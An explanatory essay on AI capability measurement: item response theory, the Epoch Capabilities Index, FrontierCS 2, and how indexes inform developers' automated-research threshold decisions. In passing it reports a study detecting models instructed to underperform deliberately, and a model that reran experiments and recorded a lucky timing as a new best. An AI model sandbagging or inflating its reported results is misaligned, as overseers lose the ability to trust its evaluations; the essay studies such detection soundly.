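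Even with complete data, the two tasks would measure different constructs. Repeated attempts average out luck, which brings the observed correlation closer to the true one. But if the true correlation between kernel and loss scores is 0.7, alignment will reduce the error in predicting one from the other by less than a quarter, no matter how many times each model runs. The evaluator would know more precisely which models are better at kernels and which are better at lowering loss, but would still have no conversion that was right for both kinds.

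Equating is most useful within a single kind of task. An evaluator could write ten kernel tasks to one blueprint, run the same models on all of them under the same conditions, and check whether the score conversions between tasks stay the same for older and newer models. If they do, a new kernel task could replace one that had leaked, and scores on the two would be nearly interchangeable. The same procedure could produce a stable scale for loss tasks and another for fine-tuning tasks, but it could not produce a valid conversion between the three kinds of task.

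## Models that infer one latent ability

No formula can convert kernel scores into loss scores for every agent, so some evaluators model the agents' abilities instead. They assume that each agent has one latent ability, that each task has a difficulty on the same scale, and that an agent's chance of success depends on the gap between the two. They then estimate the abilities and difficulties that best explain the results. Educational testers call this approach item response theory.

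### From success rates to abilities

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that a test taker succeeds on an item is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An item can be an exam question, a research task or a whole benchmark. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when ability is two units above, and 27% when ability is one unit below. The unit is called a logit, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by *e*, or about 2.72.

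Most versions also give each item a slope:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(slope × (ability − difficulty)))

An item's slope determines how sharply it separates test takers whose ability is close to its difficulty. One extra unit of ability raises the chance of success from 50% to 88% on an item with a slope of 2, but only to 62% on an item with a slope of 0.5. METR's time-horizon curve belongs to the same family of models, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, while item response theory infers difficulty from which test takers succeed.

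The method can compare AI models that never took the same test. Suppose three models have these results on two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of available scores | Fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | no result | 73% | 1 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 58% | 2 |
| Model C | no result | 50% | 50% | 3 |

If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, Model A's score of 73% corresponds to an ability of 1, and B's 88% to an ability of 2. B scored only 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3, one unit above B's ability. C scored 50% on it, so C's ability is also 3. A plain average ranks the models in the opposite order, because C was tested only on the hard benchmark and A only on the easy one.

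Model B links the two benchmarks because it took both. The fit also predicts the scores missing from the table, 12% for A on the hard benchmark and 95% for C on the easy one. If the hard benchmark's slope were unknown, the evaluator would need a second model that took both tests, because B's result alone can't determine both the slope and the difficulty.

Item response theory still weights items, through their slopes. If the slopes are equal and everyone attempts every item, a test taker's estimated ability depends only on how many items they got right. If the slopes differ, each success counts in proportion to its item's slope. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. An item gets a steep slope when its results closely follow those on the other items. A fine-tuning task that ranked agents differently from every other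 task would get a shallow slope and count for little, however important fine-tuning was to research.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index treats each whole benchmark as one item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set out the method, which uses the same curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The first fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The researchers dropped any model with three or fewer scores so that the benchmarks would overlap more. A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, but other models connect them, as model B connected A and C.

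Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

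The equation uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers originally set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of about 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two scores are fixed, so they have no uncertainty, and the 90% interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. Percentage comparisons are meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero, so scores of 150 and 130 don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

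*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses R-squared, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, to measure how well the curve fits. R-squared averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. One number per model therefore explains most of the variation, but the remaining errors can be large. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

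Models with the same index score can also differ widely on a single benchmark. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 nano the same score, 139.2, at particular reasoning settings. Claude got 58% and GPT-5 nano got 74% on a set of problems modeled on a mathematics competition.

The researchers conceded from the start that no single number fully captures what a model can do, but they used one for simplicity and to see whether the results would be informative. As a test, they used the index to predict METR's time horizons and got an R-squared of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks with enough data. This is some evidence that the index captures something beyond the benchmarks that went into it, although time horizons also come from automatically graded tests rather than ordinary work.

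### FrontierCS 2

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) adapts Epoch's method to research tasks. It describes 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. For nearly all of them, the researchers took a published paper's code and deleted the part that implemented the paper's main contribution. The agent has to write a replacement that beats the original, which serves as the reference solution.

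The agent gets five hours. It can submit changes at any time and see how they score on a development test, then chooses a final version. A separate program tests that version, usually on some cases the agent has never seen. A run passes only if it beats the reference solution on every metric in every test case. On a task to speed up video generation, for instance, the agent's code must take at most 0.96 times as long as the reference solution while keeping three measures of image quality within narrow bands.

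Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 28 of its 48 runs (58%). None of the other eleven agents passed half of its runs. All twelve agents failed the same 16 tasks, and Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 32 tasks that at least one agent passed.

The researchers then put agents and tasks on one scale, the FrontierCS Capabilities Index, in these steps:

1. They collected 624 runs, one by each of 13 agents on each task. The thirteenth agent, Kimi K2.7, only marks the scale's zero. A run with no final submission scored 0, as did two runs by Gemini 4 Argon that the model's provider refused to carry out.
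2. For each run, they recorded which metrics beat the reference solution. If every run on a task either beat two metrics or missed both, they merged the two, since counting them separately would make the task look harder than it is. This left 115 groups of metrics.
3. They also measured how far each run's final score, from 0 to 100, was above or below the reference solution's, and divided the difference by the spread of scores on that task. They call the result the margin.
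4. They gave each agent a strength, each group of metrics a difficulty, and each run its own "run effect", which moves all of that run's results up or down together:

 P(beats a group) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength + run effect − difficulty))

5. They assumed that the margin also rises with strength and the run effect:

 expected margin = 0.597 × (strength + run effect − tie level)

The tie level is the strength at which an agent would, on average, match the reference solution's score. The estimated strengths and difficulties are those that best explained all the runs, under mild starting assumptions that kept every estimate finite. Subtracting Kimi K2.7's strength from each agent's and multiplying by ten gives a scale on which ten points equal one logit.

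The model includes a run effect because results from the same run aren't independent. An agent that finds one good idea may beat the reference on speed, latency and memory at once, and counting these as three separate successes would exaggerate the evidence that the agent is strong.

The fit also treats some margins as censored. A run can outscore the reference solution and still fail, because the score averages over weaknesses that the pass rule doesn't allow. Most runs that outscored the reference failed. For such runs, the researchers recorded only that the margin was at least zero.

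### Passes survive a change of unit and margins don't

Suppose the reference code takes 10 milliseconds and four agents' programs take 5, 8, 20 and 40. The first two beat the reference whatever unit of time is used, so this half of the data is scale invariant, as METR's passing marks are. The choice of threshold is still a judgment. If programs had to take at most 0.75 times as long as the reference instead of 0.96, the 8-millisecond program would fail.

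The margin depends on the unit. If a task's score falls linearly with running time, the 5-millisecond program is 5 units ahead of the reference and the 20-millisecond program is 10 units behind. If the score falls with the logarithm of running time, the first program is as far ahead of the reference as the second is behind, because each differs from it by a factor of two. Dividing by the task's spread doesn't show which scale is right, because it changes both differences by the same factor.

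Dividing by the spread would at least cancel a simple rescaling, such as scoring a task from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 100. But Mang and colleagues set a minimum divisor of 5.78 points to stop tasks with very similar scores from producing very large margins. That minimum is the median spread, so about half the tasks fall below it. Their margins are score differences divided by 5.78, so halving the scores on one of these tasks would halve its margins.

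The final scores also depend on conversions between units. In one task, the agent compresses the working memory that a language model keeps of a text, and the score combines speed with the share of questions the model still answers correctly. A tenfold speedup raises the score about as much as an increase in correct answers from 80% to 84%. In another task, Muse Wonder 1.0 shrank private database lookups far more than any other passing run, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller reduction. The researchers noticed Muse Wonder 1.0's better idea only when they read the code.

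Margins influence the index less than passes do. With the fitted values, one margin gives roughly a quarter as much information about an agent's strength as one group of metrics whose difficulty matches the agent. Margins matter more when a task is far too hard, because nearly every agent misses the same metrics and the misses reveal little. For the 16 tasks that no agent passed, the passes and failures can show that a task is hard for current agents but give little information about how hard. The estimate then depends partly on margins and partly on the starting assumptions.

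### Twenty points of variation between runs

The run effect has a standard deviation of 20.4 points, or about two logits. If one agent is 20 points stronger than another, differences between runs still put the weaker agent ahead on about a quarter of tasks. The variation also makes success depend less on strength. An agent ten points above a metric's difficulty would beat that metric 73% of the time when the run effect is zero, but only about 65% of the time averaged over all runs.

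Some of this variation may be specialization rather than luck. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the fit can't separate a lucky run from a task that suits the agent. If Claude Opus 5.5 were consistently good at designing circuits and poor at databases, the fitted run effects would be positive on circuit tasks and negative on database tasks. The 20 points could therefore include the specialization that a single scale leaves out. Several runs of each agent on each task would separate luck from specialization, because only luck would change from run to run.

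To see how much the index depends on the choice of tasks, Mang and colleagues drew 48 tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, and refitted the strengths. They did this 500 times. The resulting 90% intervals separate only agents that are far apart on the scale. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first, GPT-6 Astra second and GPT-6.1 Sol third, but agents with similar strengths could change order with different tasks. The researchers don't rank individual tasks by difficulty because those estimates are too uncertain.

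Which model leads also depends on the budget. When the researchers counted any run that exceeded a spending limit as a failure, Claude Opus 5.5 led at the highest limits and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the lowest, though DeepSeek's lead depends on how they priced its text. The latent ability therefore describes an AI model with a particular scaffold and budget.

### Why equal intervals are a modeling choice

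In the earlier example, models A, B and C had abilities of 1, 2 and 3. B seems to be as far ahead of A as C is ahead of B. But the same results fit another scale equally well. Replace each ability with strength = e^ability and each difficulty with hardness = e^difficulty. The Rasch equation becomes

P(success) = strength ÷ (strength + hardness)

| | Ability | Lead over previous model | Strength | Lead over previous model |
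|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | | 2.7 | |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

The hard benchmark has a hardness of 20.1, so B's predicted score is 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 20.1), or 27%, just as before. Every other prediction is also the same, but C's lead over B is now 2.7 times as large as B's lead over A. Benchmark results therefore can't show which scale is right.

The same is true of any stretch that preserves the order of the models. If a stretch turns an ability of 2 into 5, for example, the evaluator can redraw each item's curve so that 5 now has the success rate that 2 had before. The data determine the order of the models and how likely each one is to succeed on each item, but not the distances between their abilities.

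Distances become fixed only when the evaluator assumes that every item's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that this assumption creates the intervals in Epoch's index and is doubtful for AI benchmarks. He notes that Epoch's researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well as the logistic curve (R-squared of 0.868 compared with 0.864). Going from 85% to 95% takes three times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 60% on the logistic curve, but the same amount on the straight line.

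The choice of curve usually has less effect on the overall results. Lewis calls this problem relatively minor, since Epoch's scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. In Costa's comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro, the probit, another common S-shaped curve, gave a slope of 1.04, close to the logistic curve's 0.98.

The shape of the scale matters more when people ask whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the capability of the best models rises roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. It also finds that 0.19 units corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so this rise is equivalent to horizons growing more than sevenfold a year. Much the same improvement therefore looks steady when measured in capability units but exponential when measured in time horizons.

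People's impressions don't settle the question either. Lewis notes that in the first version of Epoch's index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users had found the earlier step more impressive. Epoch's researchers suggested that people had grown used to the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the data on older models were too sparse. Lewis argues that the intervals come from the modeling assumptions and need not match anyone's sense of progress.

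A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, because the two liquids don't expand in exactly the same way. Similarly, fixing two points on a capability scale doesn't determine the spacing of the rest, whether those points are Epoch's two fixed models or a baseline and a reference solution. Physicists developed a theory of heat that gave them a reason to prefer one temperature scale, but no comparable theory of AI capability exists yet.

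A logit has a clearer meaning than "one unit of capability" because it refers to the odds of success, but those odds depend on consistency as well as typical performance. Suppose one agent's kernels are usually 5% faster than another's. If both agents' results vary by 50% from run to run, the first agent will win only slightly more than half the time. If they vary by 1%, it will win almost always, and the difference in logits will be much larger even though the typical speeds are the same.

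Lewis also worries that the benchmarks change along with the models. Epoch's index shows capabilities rising faster from 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, and many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and reasoning. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from giving reasoning models more reasoning tests. He calls his analysis far from conclusive, because the same pattern could appear if the models really had improved faster and the fit had measured them correctly.

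### Few agents and unequal slopes

Item response theory was developed for tests that thousands of people take, but AI evaluations usually have far fewer test takers and far more items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods under 18,000 sets of conditions. They simulated the data from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true abilities and item parameters. The classical methods sometimes couldn't handle very large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities often don't follow one, because AI models come in clusters, such as large and small versions of the same system.

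Slopes are especially hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They split the models into two halves, found the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half, and checked those slopes in the other. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the questions kept only 28% of their steepness, so much of their apparent precision was due to chance. When the researchers added assumptions that discouraged extreme slopes, the questions kept 68%.

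FrontierCS 2 gives all 115 of its groups of metrics the same slope, as the Rasch model does, because separate slopes would be mostly guesswork with only 13 agents. Ten more points therefore multiply the odds of beating any metric by 2.72, for a given run effect. In Epoch's index, the multiplier for ten points varies because slopes differ from benchmark to benchmark.

However, the tasks may not have equal slopes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that slopes varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all of them. The slopes of research metrics might vary less, but 13 agents are too few to tell. According to Lewis, evaluators can get a scale with real units if they make strict assumptions and select tests that satisfy them, but the units measure the odds of passing those tests and may not be proportional to the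 ability that people care about. If evaluators drop the assumptions, they can include any test, but the scale gives only an order.

### Models with several abilities

Item response theory can also give each agent several abilities. Each item then has a separate loading for each ability:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(loading₁ × ability₁ + loading₂ × ability₂ − difficulty))

Suppose one agent has an ability of 3 at kernels and 0 at training, and another has the reverse. A kernel task has loadings of 1 on kernels and 0.2 on training, a training task has the opposite loadings, and both have a difficulty of 1.5. The first agent succeeds on 82% of attempts at the kernel task and 29% at the training task, and the second agent's results are the other way round. A model that infers one ability per agent would have to give both the same value and predict about 55% for each agent on both tasks, so every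 prediction would be wrong by about 26 percentage points.

In this equation, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognizing a person by face or by voice, where either ability may be enough. Research often requires several abilities together. An agent that writes excellent code will still fail if it can't choose a sensible experiment. For such tasks, evaluators would need a different equation in which success requires every ability.

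A statistical model with several latent abilities can fit benchmark scores much better than a model with one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance across their safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. The single factor fitted poorly because AI models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless requests that looked harmful. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77, and a single safety score would have hidden this trade-off.

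Rating models on many separate abilities can also be useful. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) rated 41 models on 35 mathematical abilities and used the ratings to predict answers to unseen questions. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success 80% to 89% of the time when the unseen questions came from the same benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell only slightly, to between 77% and 86%, when they came from a different benchmark.

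The argument for one ability is that AI models differ from one another less than people do. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) notes that language models all learn mainly by predicting text, and hypothesizes that this shared training dominates their performance on many benchmarks. This seems plausible for exam questions, which the paper used to test the idea. It is less obviously true of research agents, which developers also train heavily on particular kinds of coding and tool use.

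Adding abilities doesn't make the scale less arbitrary. An evaluator could replace "kernel ability" and "training ability" with their sum and their difference, adjust the loadings, and get identical predictions. The sum would look like general research skill, and the difference like relative strength at kernels. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) therefore criticizes studies that let the computer find the abilities and name them afterward. It instead uses the exam's design to fix in advance which questions should depend on which ability, so that the data could show the assignment was wrong.

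For research tasks, an evaluator could make the same kind of prediction by assigning kernel tasks to one ability and training tasks to another before seeing any results. Each agent would then get two scores, and the evaluator would still have to choose how to weight them to produce an overall ranking.

### Uses that need only predictions

Defenders of these models mostly accept that the intervals on the scale are a convention. One reader replied to Lewis that nearly everyone who works on such metrics already agrees with him. Defenders instead justify the models by what they can predict, since predicted success rates stay the same however the scale is stretched.

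One such use is reducing the cost of evaluation. A question is most informative when a model has about an even chance of answering it correctly, so an evaluator can choose each question based on the previous answers and skip those that are far too easy or too hard. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions chosen this way were enough to estimate the full score on several of their benchmarks, which cut costs by 97% to 99%. This method would help even more with research tasks that each take hours, but evaluators would first need enough agents and repeated runs to know how difficult each task is.

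These models can also expose suspicious results. An agent that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of results, even if its total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed AI models to behave differently on only some of the questions. Their method caught at least 80% of these cases while also flagging 10% of ordinary models. A similar check on research agents could flag a leaked solution or deliberate underperformance. It would be much weaker on FrontierCS 2, where a typical run effect of 20 points makes surprising failures and successes common.

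## What an aggregate index can support in a threshold decision

Several AI developers have published policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. Each threshold describes something a model could do or cause, so an index helps with the decision only if someone can connect its scores to that description.

### What the thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for automated research that a model can reach in either of two ways. It could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically because AI is doing the research. Anthropic would conclude that this had happened if:

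- AI's overall capabilities were improving, or Anthropic expected them to improve, at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it had seen before AI contributed much to research, measured over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research could plausibly explain much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

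"Twice the rate" means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at twice the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026, after readers noted that the earlier wording could refer to either AI's capabilities or researchers' productivity. It expects researchers' productivity would have to much more than double before the rate of progress doubled.

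OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds in similar terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a "High" level for self-improvement, at which a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for months. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

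None of these definitions includes a score. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Developers also assess each kind of danger separately. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. An average across all kinds of danger could have hidden that finding.

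Thresholds based on the pace of progress also need a scale on which distances are meaningful. The same improvement can look steady in the units of Epoch's index and exponential in time horizons, so a doubling might never trigger a policy on the first scale but trigger it every year on the second. Anthropic's example avoids this problem because it measures progress in multiples of computing power and efficiency, but benchmark indexes don't use that unit.

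### Ruling out and ruling in

If automating AI research requires writing fast kernels, then a model that can't write one can't automate AI research. Passing the kernel task proves much less, because automating research takes many other skills too. Evaluators say they "rule out" a capability when they use a failure to show that a model lacks it, and "rule in" a capability when they use a success to show that a model has it.

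Passing and failing a test suite can change an evaluator's estimate by very different amounts. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could automate research. The suite would be passed by 95% of models that could automate research and 60% of models that couldn't. If the new model fails, the chance drops to 1.4%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to 15%. If 95% of the models that couldn't automate research also passed, neither result would change the estimate.

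A failure is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. A capable model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a hard task would fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, but ten in a row only 3% of the time. Mistakes in the setup can also make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic had to rerun its research tasks on Claude Opus 4.6 after discovering a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at once, even when they could handle a million. The new scores didn't change its earlier conclusions.

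Averages are a poor way to rule out a capability. A model can have a low average because it failed tasks that AI research doesn't require, such as some of AutoLab's puzzles, or a fairly high average even though it failed the one task that matters.

### The decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to rely on its suite of research tasks to rule out dangerous research ability. By April 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, recent models were passing nearly all of the suite's marks, and Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that a model fell short of the threshold. Mythos Preview still missed one mark, on the compiler task. Missing it would have been enough to rule the capability out if reaching that mark were necessary for automating research, but Anthropic did not make that argument.

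Anthropic instead based its decision mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment, which drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Staff had used Mythos Preview extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgment was hard to show to outsiders, because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test.

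In a survey of 18 people at Anthropic, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. A follow-up would need to include the people who said no, since otherwise it could only lower the count.

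The survey respondents reported weaknesses in managing week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding priorities, checking results and research taste. In one example Anthropic published, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code in the hope of a lucky timing. It noted a stable median of 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best. An evaluator who looked only at the best time would have credited the model with a 1.4% improvement that was due to luck.

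Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution required five key insights. It rediscovered four of them, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But they found that Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. They also warned that the problem was unusually easy to check, which may have made it unusually easy for an AI to solve.

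### Testing for a change of pace

Anthropic also looked for signs that its models were improving faster. It built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It kept only the Anthropic models that had set a new high on the index, split them into an earlier and a later period, and fitted a line to each. The later slope divided by the earlier one shows how much progress sped up.

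Anthropic tried three dividing points, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Progress in the later period was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which it chose. A simple example shows why the dividing point matters so much. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, with these scores:

| Year | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 125 |

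Progress is steady at ten points a year until the last model, which gains ten points in half a year. If the evaluator divides the periods at year 1.5 and counts the model at that date in both, the later slope is 20 points a year and the ratio is 2.0. Dividing at year 1.0 gives a ratio of 1.5, and dividing at year 0.5 gives 1.3. The ratio also depends heavily on the last model's score. If that score were 122 instead of 125, the ratio of 2.0 would fall to 1.4, and at 128 it would rise to 2.6.

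The newest model's score is usually the least certain. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them were useful for estimating its position. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method probably understates the uncertainty, because the refits reuse most of the same benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread of such refits is only about half the true standard error. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could strengthen or weaken the model's apparent lead.

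Anthropic argues that the slope test is still useful because, if overall progress hasn't accelerated, the company can be reasonably sure that AI hasn't accelerated it. This is a sensible starting point, but the test could miss a feedback loop that makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose human researchers normally add 10 points a year to the index, but good ideas become scarcer and their contribution falls to 6. If AI adds another 6, the index rises by 12 points a year, only 1.2 times the earlier rate, even though AI contributes half the gain.

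### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

The slope test could not show why progress had accelerated. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace:

- It could trace the identifiable gains to human research. The people involved said that they had received no significant help from the AI models available at the time.
- The slope showed how quickly Anthropic had built Mythos Preview. Any AI contribution to that came from earlier models, and the new model's effect on its successors had yet to appear.
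- Technical staff reported a wide range of productivity gains from Mythos Preview, with a geometric mean of about fourfold compared with using no AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments.
- Employees had claimed in the first weeks that Mythos Preview made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic investigated, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or the model had carried out a person's idea.

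The evidence about human research is the most direct, but Anthropic couldn't publish the details because they were commercially sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information. The argument about timing is less reassuring, because if less capable models had already accelerated research, Mythos Preview would presumably accelerate it more, and the current policy covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

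The productivity argument depends on a quantity called elasticity. In a simple model, the speedup in overall progress equals the productivity gain raised to the power of the elasticity:

speedup in progress = (productivity gain)^elasticity

Anthropic estimated that staff would need gains of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what they reported, to double the pace of progress. In the simple model, this implies an elasticity of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. The argument therefore depends mostly on the elasticity, which is harder to measure than any benchmark score.

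Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### METR's assessment seven months later

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

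These results are too close to the threshold to show by themselves which side the true ratio is on. If the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. That calculation covers only the uncertainty within one analysis, and switching to another analysis can move the estimate by more than its distance from the threshold.

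Anthropic had attributed the acceleration in April to human researchers, but METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. These views are compatible because METR also thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

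Whether a threshold has been met can depend on its exact wording. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it 1.8-fold. That falls short of a rule under which AI must double the pace by itself. But Anthropic's current policy requires the overall pace to double and automation only to be a substantial reason, so the same figures could be enough.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

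Cotra (2026), who didn't take part in METR's assessment, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on the public report and the wording of the company's policy. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The index brought both sides close to the same conclusion, but the final decision depended on how they read the policy and how much of the acceleration they attributed to AI.

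### Setting a cut score

A developer could instead choose a cut score on an index and treat any model above it as dangerous. Exam boards have set cut scores for decades. In a widely used method that William Angoff described in 1971, a panel of teachers or practitioners imagines a candidate who is barely good enough to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. If the chances on three questions are 90%, 70% and 50%, the cut score is their sum, 2.1 out of 3. In another method, judges identify people who are clearly competent and people who clearly aren't, give both groups the exam, and put the cut score where it best separates them.

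Both methods depend on experience that AI developers don't have. A nursing instructor has taught many students who were barely ready to practice, but nobody has observed a series of AI models that were barely able to double the pace of research. The two-group method is even harder because it needs several models known to be above the threshold. Experts could still use their judgment to set a cut score, but that score would be a forecast.

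Even with a well-chosen cut score, it can be unclear whether a model's true score is above the cut. Suppose a model scores 62 on an index with a standard error of 4, and the cut score is 65. Its score is 0.75 standard errors below the cut. If errors follow a bell curve and every true score was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 23% chance that its true score is above 65.

The evaluator can reduce this doubt by adding tasks. Halving the standard error from 4 to 2 takes about four times as many tasks and would lower the chance from 23% to 7%. Uncertainty about the cut score increases the doubt. If the panel's cut score has a standard error of 3, the combined standard error is √(4² + 3²), or 5, and the chance rises from 23% to 27%.

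The chance that the true score is above the cut also depends on how similar models have scored. Suppose models built in a similar way usually score around 55, with a standard deviation of 6. The evaluator should then suspect that 62 was partly luck, and the chance of a true score above 65 falls to about 6%. If similar models usually score around 68, the chance is about 36%. An evaluator who reports only that the model scored below the cut leaves out these probabilities.

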